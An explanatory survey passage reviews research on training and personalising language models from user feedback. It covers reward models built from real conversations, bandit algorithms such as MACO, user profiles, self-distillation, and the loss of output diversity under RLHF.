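The last bias is mood carried over from earlier turns. Someone who has just written "best day ever!!" may give a thumbs-up even to a dull reply. The user-signal models relied too much on such clues and too little on the reply being scored. This is a serious problem for selection, because all the candidate replies to a message follow the same conversation. If the score depends mostly on the conversation, the candidates will get nearly equal scores, and a model that predicts thumbs-up well could still be useless for choosing between them.

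Nie and colleagues do not report how large each bias was, and their product is for entertainment. People may exchange fewer goodbyes with a coding assistant, but delayed feedback could affect any assistant that needs to ask questions.

### Is written feedback too noisy to use?

Written follow-ups avoid some of these problems because a user who complains about a missing step at least identifies the step. Researchers disagree about whether this detail makes follow-ups useful for improving a model.

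Liu and colleagues collected conversations in which users seemed to have objected to an answer. They asked GPT-4o-mini to write better answers, giving it either the original answer and the user's objection or only the original request. A reward model then compared the two kinds of new answer. On one set of logs, the answers written using the objection won only 19% of comparisons when the reward model was given just the request, and 48% when it was also given the objection. On WildChat, they won 9% and 44%.

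The researchers also trained two small models on the rewritten answers. Compared with starting afresh, using the objections improved scores in three of four comparisons on MT-Bench, a set of short questions. On WildBench, which has longer and more detailed requests, it lowered scores in all four, with the largest drop from 51.7 to 31.8. One explanation they offer is that the training taught models to guess at unstated wishes, which may help with a vague question but can hurt when the user has already spelled out what they want.

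The poor results could come partly from bad detection. In hand-labelled conversations, the automatic detector found only 36% of the feedback, and about four in ten of the messages it flagged were not feedback. Some of the messages counted as objections may therefore not have been objections.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues blame the evaluation instead. They checked whether each new answer fixed the problem the user had raised. In real conversations, seeing the feedback raised the share of problems fixed from 70% to 89% for a large model and from 26% to 53% for a small one. Yet an LLM judge that did not see the feedback usually preferred the answers written without it, often even when only the feedback-informed answer had fixed the problem.

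They offer two reasons. Without a specific complaint, the large model focused more on style, and judges seem to prefer polished responses. Judges also have trouble with errors they could not have fixed themselves. When the large model judged the small model's repairs, it chose correctly 88% of the time for errors it could fix unaided and 72% of the time for errors it needed the feedback to fix.

An experiment at Meta supports the idea that a poor test can hide a real improvement. Nie and colleagues trained a reward model on pairs of replies, each labeled with one annotator's choice. On test pairs also labeled by a single annotator, training raised accuracy only from 59% to 60%. On pairs where three annotators agreed, it raised accuracy from 67% to 71%. Single annotators' choices were too noisy to measure the improvement, even though the model had learned from them.

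The case against the judges also has weaknesses. On real conversations, the automatic decisions about which problems were fixed agreed only weakly with a human annotator's (kappa 0.24). Part of the gain also comes from the test's design, since it asked whether an answer addressed a complaint that only one of the two writers had seen. An answer can address the complaint and still get worse in other ways.

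A judge that can't see the user's objection doesn't fully explain Liu and colleagues' results either, because their feedback-informed answers failed to win even when the reward model could read the objection. The two studies also used different comparisons. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had both writers revise the faulty answer, while Liu and colleagues let one of them start afresh. A capable model may do better when it isn't given a poor draft to revise.

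Together, the two studies make a good case that a user's complaint helps to repair the answer it is about. The evidence that it improves answers to other people's requests is much weaker, because Don-Yehiya and colleagues expect their result to carry over to training but did not train a model to test this.

### A reward model from real conversations

Peng and colleagues have the most encouraging result on that question. They used a language model to sort the WildChat follow-ups into five levels of satisfaction. They then discarded the unclear middle level, which left about 186,000 exchanges, and numbered the other four from 1 (outright rejection) to 4 (explicit satisfaction).

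The Bradley–Terry method needs two answers to compare, but each of these users had seen only one. The new reward model, WildReward, therefore predicts the level directly. For each answer it estimates three probabilities, that the level is above 1, above 2 and above 3, and adds them up:

score = 1 + P(level > 1) + P(level > 2) + P(level > 3).

If the probabilities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, the score is 2.6, the average level under the model's predictions. Unlike a Bradley–Terry score, this number is meant to have the same meaning for every request, so a developer could withhold any answer that scores below 2.

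On standard tests, WildReward did about as well as conventional reward models, which are trained on annotators' comparisons. On a test in which style and length are misleading, it chose correctly 70% of the time, compared with 63% for the best conventional model. On RewardBench, a more general test, it scored 86%, compared with 95% for the best conventional model. WildReward was built on a newer language model than the others, so the user data may not account for all of its performance. Training a small Llama model with WildReward raised that model's average score over six benchmarks from 58.1 to 62.6, compared with 60.4 when one of the conventional reward models was used.

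A few bad labels had a large effect. Users sometimes complain when a model correctly refuses a dangerous request, and Peng and colleagues found and corrected 572 of these complaints, about 0.3% of the data. The correction raised the share of tests in which the smaller version of WildReward preferred a proper refusal from 28.5% to 90.4%. But on harmless requests, the share of tests in which the model preferred a helpful answer to a refusal fell from 97% to 72%, a drop that Peng and colleagues do not discuss.

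WildReward was also clearly better than conventional reward models at predicting which answers in new WildChat conversations had pleased users. That test compares answers to different requests, so a model could do well by recognising which tasks tend to get good reactions, the shortcut that worried the Meta team. The test's labels also came from much the same automatic process as the training data. The tests that compare two answers to the same request are therefore better evidence that WildReward can judge quality.

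When Peng and colleagues trained reward models on pairs of equal-sized datasets, the dataset with ten times as many users consistently produced the better model. Yet WildReward has no information about the user beyond what the conversation reveals. If two students open a chat with the same question about recursion, it will rank the candidate answers identically for both, even if only one of them likes answers with code.

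## Following one user's preferences

A system that treats those two students differently has to learn what each of them likes from very little data. A company can collect millions of reactions from its users as a group, but one student might ask 50 programming questions in a term and rate five of the answers. Each answer should therefore help the student now and also prompt a reaction that helps the system choose the next answer.

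### Trying answers out

Computer scientists call this a bandit problem, after "one-armed bandit", an old name for a slot machine. A gambler in front of a row of machines doesn't know how much each one pays. Each pull wins some money and gives information about that machine only. The gambler has to balance trying unfamiliar machines against playing the one that has paid best so far.

Suppose a student likes 80% of code explanations and 60% of jokes. A program tries each style once and from then on uses whichever has the better average rating. There is a 12% chance (0.2 × 0.6) that the student dislikes the first code explanation and likes the first joke. The program will then tell jokes forever, because the average for code stays at zero and the average for jokes can never fall to zero. Choosing a style at random each time avoids this, but about half of the answers will be jokes, however clear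 it becomes that the student prefers code.

Regret measures both mistakes as the total reward lost by not showing the best response every time. Each joke loses 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 on average, so after 100 answers the program that tells only jokes has a regret of 20, and the one that chooses at random has a regret of about 10. In both cases, regret keeps growing at a constant rate. A good bandit algorithm tries the weaker options less and less often, so its regret grows more and more slowly.

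Zhou and colleagues used a bandit algorithm to find the best maths prompt. Trying a bad prompt wasted only computing time, so all that mattered was the final choice. Learning from a live user is harder in this respect, because the user has to read every weak answer.

### Describing taste with numbers

Dai and colleagues built one set of 455 candidate responses, and no user would rate all of them even once. Their algorithm, MACO, therefore uses each rating to learn about many responses. It describes a response by a vector x, a list of numbers from an embedding model, which gives similar lists to texts with similar meanings. Another list of the same length, θ, describes the user's taste. The algorithm doesn't have θ and must estimate it from reactions, which it assumes follow a linear model:

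reward = x·θ + noise.

The dot product x·θ multiplies each number in x by the matching number in θ and adds up the results. The noise covers everything else that affects a rating, such as the user's mood.

Suppose the vectors have just two numbers, for formality and humour. A formal explanation of recursion is (1, 0), a humorous one is (0, 1), and a mixture of the two is (0.71, 0.71). For a user with θ = (0.2, 0.9), the expected rewards are 0.2 for the formal answer, 0.9 for the humorous one and 0.78 for the mixture. A rating of the mixture now says something about the other two answers as well. (The vectors in the experiments had 256 numbers, and none of them came with a label like "humour".)

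In this model, regret is a sum over all the responses shown:

regret = Σ (x_best·θ − x_shown·θ).

Each formal answer adds 0.7 to the total and each mixed one adds 0.12. A developer can calculate the total only in a simulation, because nobody knows a real user's true θ.

### How MACO narrows the choice

MACO stands for Multi-Agent Conversational Online Learning. The "agents" are the user's devices, such as a phone and a laptop, each with its own candidate responses. "Conversational" refers to direct questions about key terms such as "humorous" or "C/C++". The algorithm works in phases, each about four times as long as the one before, and every phase has the same steps:

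1. Each device looks for features that its remaining responses barely cover. If none of them contains any humour, for instance, ratings of them reveal nothing about the user's taste for humour.
2. For each gap, a central server finds the key term that best matches the missing feature, and the device asks the user about it. The reply counts as a rating of that term's vector.
3. The device shows the remaining responses and records the user's reactions.
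4. The devices send running totals to the server, which fits one estimate of θ to all the data by least squares, the usual method for fitting a line to points.
5. Each device uses the estimate to compare its responses with the best one it has left. It drops any response that is behind by more than 2^(1−p)/√M, where p is the number of the phase and M is the number of devices.

With four devices, √M is 2, so the limit is 0.5 in the first phase and halves every time. If the estimate of θ is (0.2, 0.9) throughout, the three explanations of recursion fare as follows:

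| Phase | Limit | Formal (0.70 behind) | Mixed (0.12 behind) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | dropped | kept |
| 2 | 0.25 | – | kept |
| 3 | 0.125 | – | kept |
| 4 | 0.0625 | – | dropped |

The limit shrinks because the estimates improve. Dai and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the error in each response's estimated reward is at most half the limit. Under this bound, the first phase's estimates imply that the formal answer's true reward is at most 0.45 and the humorous answer's is at least 0.65, so the formal answer must be worse. In the third phase, the errors could still be large enough that the mixed answer's true reward is slightly higher than the humorous answer's. By the fourth phase, the errors are too small for that, so MACO drops the mixed answer.

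### The guarantee and its conditions

Dai and colleagues show that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the total regret after T rounds is at most a constant times

√(d M T log(A M log T / δ)),

where d is the length of the vectors, A is the number of responses on each device and δ is a small risk of failure that the developer chooses. Leaving the logarithm aside, four times as many rounds only double the regret, so the average loss per answer halves. Sharing data should also help. Four devices that learned separately would have four times the regret of one, while four that pool their data should have only twice as much. The paper also proves that, in the worst case, no method that asks at most one question per round can do much better.

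The experiments do not meet the conditions for this guarantee, which requires a key term close to every direction in which tastes could vary. One experiment had only 13 key terms for vectors of 256 numbers. But with enough terms, by the paper's formulas, a device with 40 responses would ask more than six questions about style for every ten responses it showed.

The phases would also be impractically long. With 40 responses on each of four devices and a 10% risk of failure, the formula requires about 20,000 answers per device before MACO drops any response. One of the paper's tests fitted six phases into 5,000 rounds, so it must have used much shorter phases than the proof assumes. The practical case for MACO therefore depends on its test results.

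### What the simulations found

In the first test, each of four devices had 40 or 50 options, drawn from 510 combinations of styles. MACO's regret was at least 8.29% lower than that of the best competing algorithm. The lead was much larger on StyleEval, a dataset of responses in styles such as "polite" and "romantic". These are the regrets with Google's embedding model:

| Algorithm | How it learns | 4 devices | 16 devices |
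|---|---|---|---|
| MACO | Pools data and asks about key terms when needed | 39 | 153 |
| ConUCB | Asks about key terms on a fixed schedule | 238 | 960 |
| Arm-Con | Asks about whole responses | 426 | 1,743 |
| ConLinUCB (three versions) | Asks about key terms, chosen in different ways | 440–1,145 | 1,793–4,635 |
| LinUCB | Uses ratings only | 496 | 2,025 |
| TRIPLE-SH | Drops responses that perform poorly | 5,847 | 22,674 |

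With four devices, MACO's regret was 84% lower than ConUCB's. The comparison favored MACO, which pooled data across devices while the other methods ran separately on each one. But according to the theory, pooling across four devices should only halve regret, which would bring ConUCB's down to about 119, still three times MACO's.

The table doesn't show the benefit that pooling should bring. MACO's regret should have doubled when the number of devices rose from four to 16, but it almost quadrupled, as it did for the algorithms that shared nothing. MACO still did better than those algorithms, but adding devices did not increase its lead.

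The regret figures are also oddly large. The rewards were cosine similarities, which range from −1 to 1, so the regret per answer cannot exceed 2. With OpenAI's embedding model, TRIPLE-SH had a regret of 7,737 across four devices. Over the stated 1,000 rounds, that is 1.93 per answer, which would mean it nearly always picked the opposite of what the user wanted. A longer run or a different reward scale seems more likely. The ranking may still be right, but the absolute figures are hard to interpret.

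Dai and colleagues gave each simulated user a preference vector and calculated every reward as the similarity between that vector and the response's, so no person rated the responses. This made the simulated users' tastes linear by construction, but real tastes may not be. A person might enjoy a joke in an explanation of recursion and hate one in an explanation of a cancer diagnosis, which a single score for humour can't express. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) analysed real chat histories and found users who wanted step-by-step reasoning in mathematics but quick takeaways in everyday advice.

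MACO also fits one preference vector to all the devices. This makes sense for one person's phone and laptop, but less so if a partner borrows one of them. Dai and colleagues suggest that the larger numbers of devices could represent a platform that groups similar users. The estimate would then describe the group's average taste. Finally, a student who would learn best from a diagram won't get one if all the candidates are text.

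### A bandit trial with real people

*Tailored Behavior-Change Messaging for Physical Activity* (Song, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) tested a simpler bandit on real users. For 28 days, participants received a daily message encouraging them to exercise and filled in a short survey. Each message did one of four things: suggest that participants track their own activity, describe the benefits of exercise, warn of the harms of inactivity, or compare participants with other people. Of the 93 people who enrolled, 54 took part actively.

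The bandit used Thompson sampling, which keeps a range of plausible values for how well each type works, draws one value for each type at random, and sends the type with the highest value. At first the draws vary widely, so the bandit tries every type. As ratings come in, the draws vary less, and it mostly sends the type that has worked best.

Participants rated messages written by GPT-4 Turbo much more highly than messages without personalised text. Ratings were similar whether the bandit or GPT-4 Turbo chose the type of message. Song and colleagues think the bandit's advantages are that its rule for choosing is transparent and that it uses the language model less. Participants' motivation changed little over the month, the measurements were noisy, and only some of them completed both surveys needed to measure these changes.

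The trial was also a weak test of whether a bandit can adapt to someone's circumstances. The algorithm predicted each rating by adding an effect of the person's current state, such as their confidence that day, to an effect of the message type. The state effect was the same for all four types, so it could not change which type had the highest predicted rating. The model would have needed a separate effect for each combination of state and type to send warnings on confident days and encouragement on other days.

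### Putting a profile in the prompt

In that trial, the text the language model wrote seems to have mattered more than the type of message the bandit picked. Three other methods build on the model's ability to write by generating a new response for the user instead of choosing one from a fixed set.

| Method | Source of information | What changes | Who judged personal fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profile in the prompt | Notes on the user, often from earlier chats | The prompt | Real users, on their own questions |
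| Self-distillation | The user's next message | The model itself | Language models playing the user |
| Reinforcement learning from conversations | Past chats and follow-ups | The model itself | A language model, with a check by ten people |

The simplest method is to keep a profile of the user. The system adds notes such as "prefers Python" or "is new to programming" to the prompt, so the user's preferences can affect the next answer without any training. Some systems insert a full description of the user, and others retrieve the notes that seem relevant to the question. For plain-language summaries, *ReLay* (2026) found that a full description generally did better than retrieval on automatic measures of personalisation.

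People are less impressed than automatic measures suggest. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people supplied questions from their own ChatGPT histories, along with notes about themselves and recent events in their lives. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro or Claude Opus 5 answered each question twice, once with nine relevant notes in the prompt and once with none. The participants then chose the answer they would rather receive. The results depended on how strongly the prompt encouraged the model to use the notes:

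| Instruction to the model | Preferred the answer with notes | Preferred the answer without | About the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use notes only if they meaningfully improve the answer | 43.3% | 40.6% | 16.1% |
| Use notes where relevant and appropriate | 38.7% | 41.9% | 19.4% |
| Use notes whenever possible | 34.6% | 49.3% | 16.2% |

The differences in the first two rows are small enough to be due to chance. Preferences also varied by model. With the middle instruction, people tended to prefer GPT's and Claude's answers with notes, but they preferred Gemini's answer without notes by 59.5% to 30.7%.

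For these comparisons, the researchers kept only the 15 of each participant's 100 questions where the notes had changed the answer most. The results therefore apply to conspicuous personalisation, and a profile that makes small adjustments might do better or go unnoticed.

Ten of the participants judged the same pairs again three days later and picked the same side in 68% of 75 comparisons. If people's earlier choices predict their later ones only about two-thirds of the time, the methods in this section, which all learn from such choices, will have trouble doing better on pairs like these.

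Automatic judges favored the answer with notes much more often than people did. In comparisons where people had a strong preference, they chose the answer with notes 45% of the time. GPT-5.2, acting as judge with the notes in view, chose it 67% of the time, and a standard reward model chose it 81% of the time. A developer who tested a memory feature only offline could easily conclude that users would like it.

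The researchers then trained a small model on the participants' choices, using features such as length, number of headings and whether the notes were relevant. It predicted new participants' strong preferences correctly 73% of the time, compared with 58% for GPT-5.2. Because it was trained on other people's choices, it predicts what users in general want from a profile, not what a particular user wants.

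### Where profiles go wrong

In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, Zhang, Liu and August (2026) separately tested several points at which a profile can fail. They used a language model to extract facts about 47 people from their public WildChat conversations and asked annotators to check those facts. The most common problem was overgeneralisation. For example, the model inferred from one translation request that the user was learning French. It also treated invented details as real, such as five years of marketing experience from a fictional cover letter.

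Models then use too many of these facts. Annotators thought about 20% of the facts were relevant to a given question, while the models marked 40–60% as relevant. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks for a gift for a cat. The model leaned towards party gifts because one of its facts about the user was that they liked lively reunions. The prompts had explicitly told the models to judge whether a fact applied.

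Even with facts that annotators had agreed were relevant, 54.6% of the personalised answers were tied with or worse than the generic ones. The annotators were guessing what someone else would want, whereas the participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* judged answers to their own questions. But in both studies, adding correct information about a user often failed to improve the answer.

Some of these errors look fixable. When Zhang and colleagues had a small trained model flag doubtful facts for revision, the share that annotators accepted rose from 58% to over 90% in a test of 250 facts. After they trained another small model to judge relevance, people agreed that 61% of the facts it selected were relevant, up from 27%. Neither fix addresses how well the model uses a fact, and the reward models that the researchers trained to judge this agreed only modestly with people's ratings.

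### Learning from the user's next message

In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) train the model on the user's follow-up messages, whereas a profile leaves the model unchanged. Their method uses the model's ability to correct an answer once it has the user's complaint.

In one of their examples, a user asks whether water is wet and requires a yes or no. The model replies "YES, water is wet", and the user objects that they wanted only YES or NO. The training program then runs the same model over the same reply, this time with the objection in the prompt. It doesn't generate a new answer. It only calculates how likely the model would now be to write each word of the old one, and gives each word a score:

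score = log [P(word | conversation, follow-up) / P(word | conversation)].

Both probabilities also depend on the earlier words in the reply. Suppose the model gave "water" a probability of 0.50, and the objection lowers it to 0.05. The score is log(0.1), or about −2.3, so training makes the word less likely. If the probability of "YES" rises from 0.6 to 0.9, its score is about +0.4, and training makes it more likely. The model thus learns to give the answer it would have given if it had already seen the complaint. This is called self-distillation because the same model is both teacher and student.

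The method doesn't need ratings, a reward model or a judge to decide whether a message counts as feedback. If the user changes the subject by asking for 27 × 4, that message has little effect on the probabilities of the earlier words, so the scores stay close to zero and the model hardly changes.

To test personalisation, Kleine Buening and colleagues had one language model play a user who liked concise, casual and beginner-friendly summaries. The trained model beat its original version in over 85% of comparisons after 50 exchanges, and in over 95% after 200. It also matched or beat the original model when the original's prompt fully described the user's preferences. When the researchers reversed those preferences after 250 exchanges, the trained model quickly reversed its style. In another test, it learned three compatible preferences in turn, including avoiding emojis and omitting filler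 praise, without losing the earlier ones.

The system would probably learn much more slowly from real users. The simulated user commented after every answer, and only on style. Jin and colleagues classified about 27% of user messages in WildChat as retries of an earlier request with some feedback added. At that rate, 50 pieces of feedback would take about 190 messages, and many of the 50 would concern one task rather than a lasting preference.

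The evaluation was also lenient. A language model judged the results using the same user description that had produced the feedback, and it was told to ignore factual accuracy, so a short, casual answer could win even if it was wrong. Training on one person's messages produces a version of the model for that person alone, which a company would have to store and run separately, while a profile only adds a few lines to a prompt.

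The same paper also reports training on real users' messages, but to improve the model for everyone. After training on 14,000 conversations, Qwen3-8B scored 51.9% on AlpacaEval, up from 49.3%, with small gains on the other main tests. A smaller version gained eight points on AlpacaEval but lost about one point on difficult maths and coding prompts. These results suggest that real users' follow-up messages contain usable information, but they don't show that the method can learn one real person's preferences.

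The wording of the feedback may matter too. Kara and Ersoy (2026), in *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, trained a small model on maths problems with two kinds of feedback. One was a correct solution, and the other was a critique that repeated the model's correct steps word for word and rewrote only the wrong ones. The critique led to 35.8% correct answers, compared with 30.6% for the solution. (The test had only 30 problems, and the researchers picked the best point in training for each measure, so the exact gap is uncertain.)

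Giving the model a different solution made its own wording less likely, even where its reasoning was right. Stating that a step was correct without repeating it had a similar effect. Users rarely repeat the parts of an answer they like, so a user who replaces a whole paragraph to fix one sentence might accidentally make the model less likely to write the other sentences. The study did not test this with users.

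### Learning to use a profile from many users

Jin and colleagues combine the two ideas by training one model on many people's conversations, with a profile of each person in the prompt, so that the model learns how to use profiles in general. A language model writes each profile as up to five points about how the person likes the assistant to respond. Preferences differed considerably among 5,000 WildChat users. About 60% seemed to prefer expert-level answers, while 24% seemed to prefer answers that a beginner could follow.

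Each training example pairs a better answer with a worse one. When a user has objected to an answer, the model rewrites it using the objection, and the rewrite is paired with the original as the better answer. For requests without feedback, the model writes 64 answers, and a reward model with access to the user's profile picks the best and worst. Training then makes the better answer in each pair more likely relative to the worse one.

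Jin and colleagues tested the models on later conversations from 100 users. OpenAI's o3 compared each answer with the one ChatGPT had originally given, using a profile drawn from the user's earlier chats. These are the shares of comparisons that each version of Llama 3.1 8B won:

| Version | Fit with the profile | Following the request | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 38.2% | 30.6% | 32.5% |
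| Untrained, profile in prompt | 39.8% | 29.2% | 31.3% |
| Trained with a reward model that ignores the user | 52.7% | 43.3% | 47.9% |
| Trained with a reward model that uses the profile | 61.0% | 46.8% | 51.3% |
| Trained on rewrites | 54.6% | 45.5% | 52.0% |
| Trained on rewrites, profile in prompt | 62.5% | 44.5% | 54.9% |

Adding a profile barely helped the untrained model but did help the model trained on rewrites, so it seems a model can learn to use a profile well. Most of the overall improvement, though, came from training with a reward model that ignored the user, which raised the score by 15.4 points. Using the profile added only another 3.4.

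The experiment also bears on the disagreement between Liu and colleagues and Don-Yehiya and colleagues about whether users' objections help a model answer other requests. Training on answers the model rewrote without seeing the objections produced an overall score of 46.3%, compared with 52.0% when it saw them. This favours Don-Yehiya and colleagues' more optimistic view. But the gain in overall score from training on rewritten answers depended heavily on filtering out poor examples. It was about 23 points with filtering and only 2.5 without.

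To avoid training on ChatGPT's text, Jin and colleagues kept the users' messages but replaced ChatGPT's answers with new ones written by Llama. The model therefore learned from complaints paired with answers the users had never seen, which weakens the link to real users' reactions.

Ten people also compared answers from the trained models with answers from the untrained one, judging 50 messages each. They preferred the model trained on rewrites 72.6% of the time and the one trained with profile-based rewards 74.0% of the time. However, they were judging other people's conversations and did not compare either model with the version trained to ignore the user, so their votes show that training improved the answers but not that people valued the personalization.

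## Output diversity and the average user

A system can learn that a student prefers explanations of recursion with code only if it sometimes shows them code. If every candidate response is in prose, the system can learn from the ratings only which prose explanation the student likes best. A developer choosing one default for everyone has the same problem, since the candidates may not include an answer that many people would have preferred.

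Output diversity is how much the responses to one prompt differ in content, style or viewpoint. A developer can measure it within one model by asking the same question many times, or between models by asking several of them the same question. Diversity is more useful when users want different things, as when they ask for a poem, than when they all want the same answer, as when they ask for 27 × 4.

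Ordinary scores miss diversity because they apply to one response at a time. Ten copies of an excellent answer get the same average score as ten very different answers of equal quality. A fixed set of responses contains only the variety that its creators included. Live feedback doesn't solve this, because users react only to the responses they receive. An assistant that always answers in the same way can have a high approval rate, but its developer still won't know what the dissatisfied users would have preferred.

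### How similar the answers are

The usual measure of diversity compares the responses' embeddings, the same kind of numerical description that MACO uses. The cosine similarity of two embeddings is close to 1 for texts with nearly the same meaning and close to 0 for unrelated texts. For n responses to one prompt, researchers average it over every pair:

average similarity = [2 / (n(n − 1))] × Σ cos(zᵢ, zⱼ),

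where zᵢ is the embedding of response i and the sum counts each pair once.

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) asked 25 models 100 open-ended questions from real chats, 50 times each. For 79% of the combinations of model and question, the average similarity between the model's answers was above 0.8. Answers from different models were also similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. Two versions of Alibaba's Qwen model wrote the same motto, word for word, for a social media page about wealth and success.

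A similarity of 0.8 is hard to interpret. Jiang and colleagues mention that answers to unrelated questions score between 0.1 and 0.2, but any two sensible answers to the same question will share a topic and much of their vocabulary. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, used responses from 43 of the original models to find a fairer baseline. Pairs of responses that gave different ideas in answer to the same question had a median similarity of about 0.7, and 20–32% of them scored above 0.8. The pairs in the original study passed 0.8 two to three times as often, so some of the convergence is real, though less than the comparison with unrelated questions suggested.

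Counting ideas avoids the problem with embeddings. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and had a language model label what each response compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of the responses. They summarised the variety with an effective number:

effective number = exp(−Σ p ln p),

where p is the share of each metaphor. Two equally common metaphors give 2, and a 90/10 split gives about 1.4. Among responses that committed to a single metaphor, the effective number was 1.86, although 617 responses had 617 chances to be different. (Time was also one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tried.)

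People might also choose the river, because it is a very old metaphor. Neither study compared the models with people. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers in a small pilot, but suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

In *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*, Davey, Adelöw and colleagues (2026) compared models' answers with answers that volunteers wrote for a public chat dataset. They gave the same 390 prompts, in 13 languages, to 23 models that anyone can download.

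| Two answers to the same prompt from... | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| the same model | 0.857 |
| different models | 0.750 |
| different people | 0.657 |

Switching models therefore closed about half the gap between one model and a group of people. The models' answers were four times as long as the people's, which could have distorted the comparison. But one model's repeated answers were still much more alike than different people's when the researchers cut every answer to 500 characters, and when they counted shared sequences of letters instead of using embeddings. They did not repeat these checks for pairs of different models, so the figure for those pairs is less certain.

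Embedding similarity can also miss differences that readers notice. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked eight people to rate 90 pairs of answers for similarity in meaning and in form, such as length and layout. Embedding similarity had a correlation of 0.42 with the meaning ratings and only 0.14 with the form ratings. A method that matched individual sentences had a correlation of 0.61 with the meaning ratings.

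Qiu and colleagues then compared 18 models on 25 measures, using a scale on which 1 means different models are as alike as repeated answers from one model, and 0 means they are no more alike than random pairs. Embedding similarity scored 0.91, the use of headings 0.24 and opening phrases 0.12. Between 2024 and 2026, individual models in five families grew more repetitive on 17 of the 22 measures that changed significantly, while differences between models grew on 14 of 21. A developer who fills a candidate set by asking several models will probably get more variety in presentation than in ideas.

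### Preferences that the options leave out

Similar replies are a particular problem when developers use them to find out what people want. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) give the example of someone who tells a chatbot, "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith, and others a secular one. If the model writes four secular replies, annotators can vote for the kindest but can't show that they would have preferred a religious one.

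The researchers surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India to see how much their preferences differ. Each person saw 20 everyday requests, each with four answers to choose from. For most requests, two answers took opposite positions on one of two scales from research on values, a third was balanced, and the fourth was a standard answer from a Llama model. One scale runs from traditional and religious values to secular and rational ones. The other runs from "survival", an emphasis on economic and physical security, to "self-expression", an emphasis on personal autonomy.

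In every country, people's average choices clustered around the balanced answers, but many people leaned in each direction. When 21 models answered the same requests in English, almost all leaned towards secular and self-expression values. Only 41% of people matched or exceeded the lowest model score on both scales.

That percentage is rough. Each person's score on a scale is based on about seven choices, so scores would have varied somewhat even if people had picked at random. People also chose among answers written to represent particular values, while the models could write anything. A GPT-4o judge then placed the models' answers on the scales. But these problems don't easily explain why nearly all the models leaned the same way.

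The bias carries over into the sets of answers that annotators see. When a model wrote four answers independently, on average only 15% of sets included a traditional answer and 30% included a survival-oriented one. Raising the temperature, which makes word choice more random, did not reliably help. Asking the model to write four answers together "that represent diverse values" raised the figures to 60% and 53%. Zhang and colleagues call this negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind of answer makes another of the same kind less likely.

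The researchers also tested whether the wider choice helps a model learn a preference. A judge picked the candidates that best fitted a target value, such as traditional values, and they trained models on its picks. With independently written candidates, the fine-tuned models beat the originals in only about half of comparisons, even when the candidates came from 21 different models. With varied candidates from a single model, they won about 70–90% of comparisons. The same judge supplied the preferences and scored the results, so the experiment shows that varied candidates help a model learn a preference, but not that real people would like the trained models better.

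Zhang and colleagues then used varied candidates to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators in the five countries. At least ten people judged the candidates for each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see where people disagree about the same prompt. Half of the annotators had at least 26 conversations each, which also makes the data useful for studying individual preferences.

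However, varied answers are harder to score. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 responses and compared the averages with scores from reward models and LLM judges. The scores matched the human averages less closely when raters disagreed about a response, and when responses were similar in quality. Some of this mismatch is unavoidable, because small differences in quality are hard for any judge to rank. But in training, a reward model that scores equally popular answers differently will still push the language model towards one of them.

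### How optimisation narrows the output

Training can make output less diverse even when the reward model is perfect. Suppose 60% of users prefer style A and 40% prefer style B. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the reward gap that predicts this split is

g = ln(0.6 / 0.4) = ln 1.5 ≈ 0.41.

Let q be the share of answers in style A before training and p the share afterwards. With two styles and a KL penalty of strength β, training maximises

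p·g − β[p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))].

Setting the derivative with respect to p to zero gives

ln(p/(1 − p)) = ln(q/(1 − q)) + g/β.

The odds of style A after training are therefore the starting odds multiplied by 1.5^(1/β). If the model starts with an even split, the results are:

| Penalty strength β | Odds of A | Share of A | Effective number of styles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 60% | 1.96 |
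| 0.5 | 2.25 | 69% | 1.85 |
| 0.2 | 7.6 | 88% | 1.43 |
| 0.1 | 57.7 | 98.3% | 1.09 |

With a weak penalty, the model gives almost all its answers in the style that a modest majority of users prefer. Style B is only slightly less popular, but each answer in style B earns slightly less reward, and the penalty is too small to offset the difference.

The result also depends on the starting model. If it writes 80% of its answers in style B, training with β = 1 leaves it using style A only 27% of the time, although most users prefer A. This happens because the penalty keeps the model close to its starting point, which may not reflect users' preferences well.

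Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) analyse both effects in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*. They call the extreme case, in which the trained model virtually ignores the minority's preference, "preference collapse". Stopping training early reduces the distortion but doesn't remove it, because training still moves the model toward the wrong target.

The correction replaces the KL penalty with a reward for variety. Training then maximises the average of r − ln π, where r is the reward of a response and π is the probability that the model gives it. In the example, the best split is 60/40, whatever split the model starts with.

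In practice, the first version produced nonsense, including a response to one question that only repeated the word "thank". Most possible strings of words are meaningless, and the original penalty had kept the model from producing them. Xiao and colleagues therefore applied the new term only to responses that were reasonably likely under the starting model, and kept the KL penalty for the rest.

The revised method brought two small models closer to their reward models' preferences, though no people judged the responses. On a measure where zero is a perfect match, Llama-2-7B improved from 2.23 to 1.57 and OPT-1.3B from 1.16 to 0.68. But the Llama model's responses more than doubled in length, and their entropy, a measure of diversity, fell from 1.05 to 0.79, although the method was meant to preserve variety.

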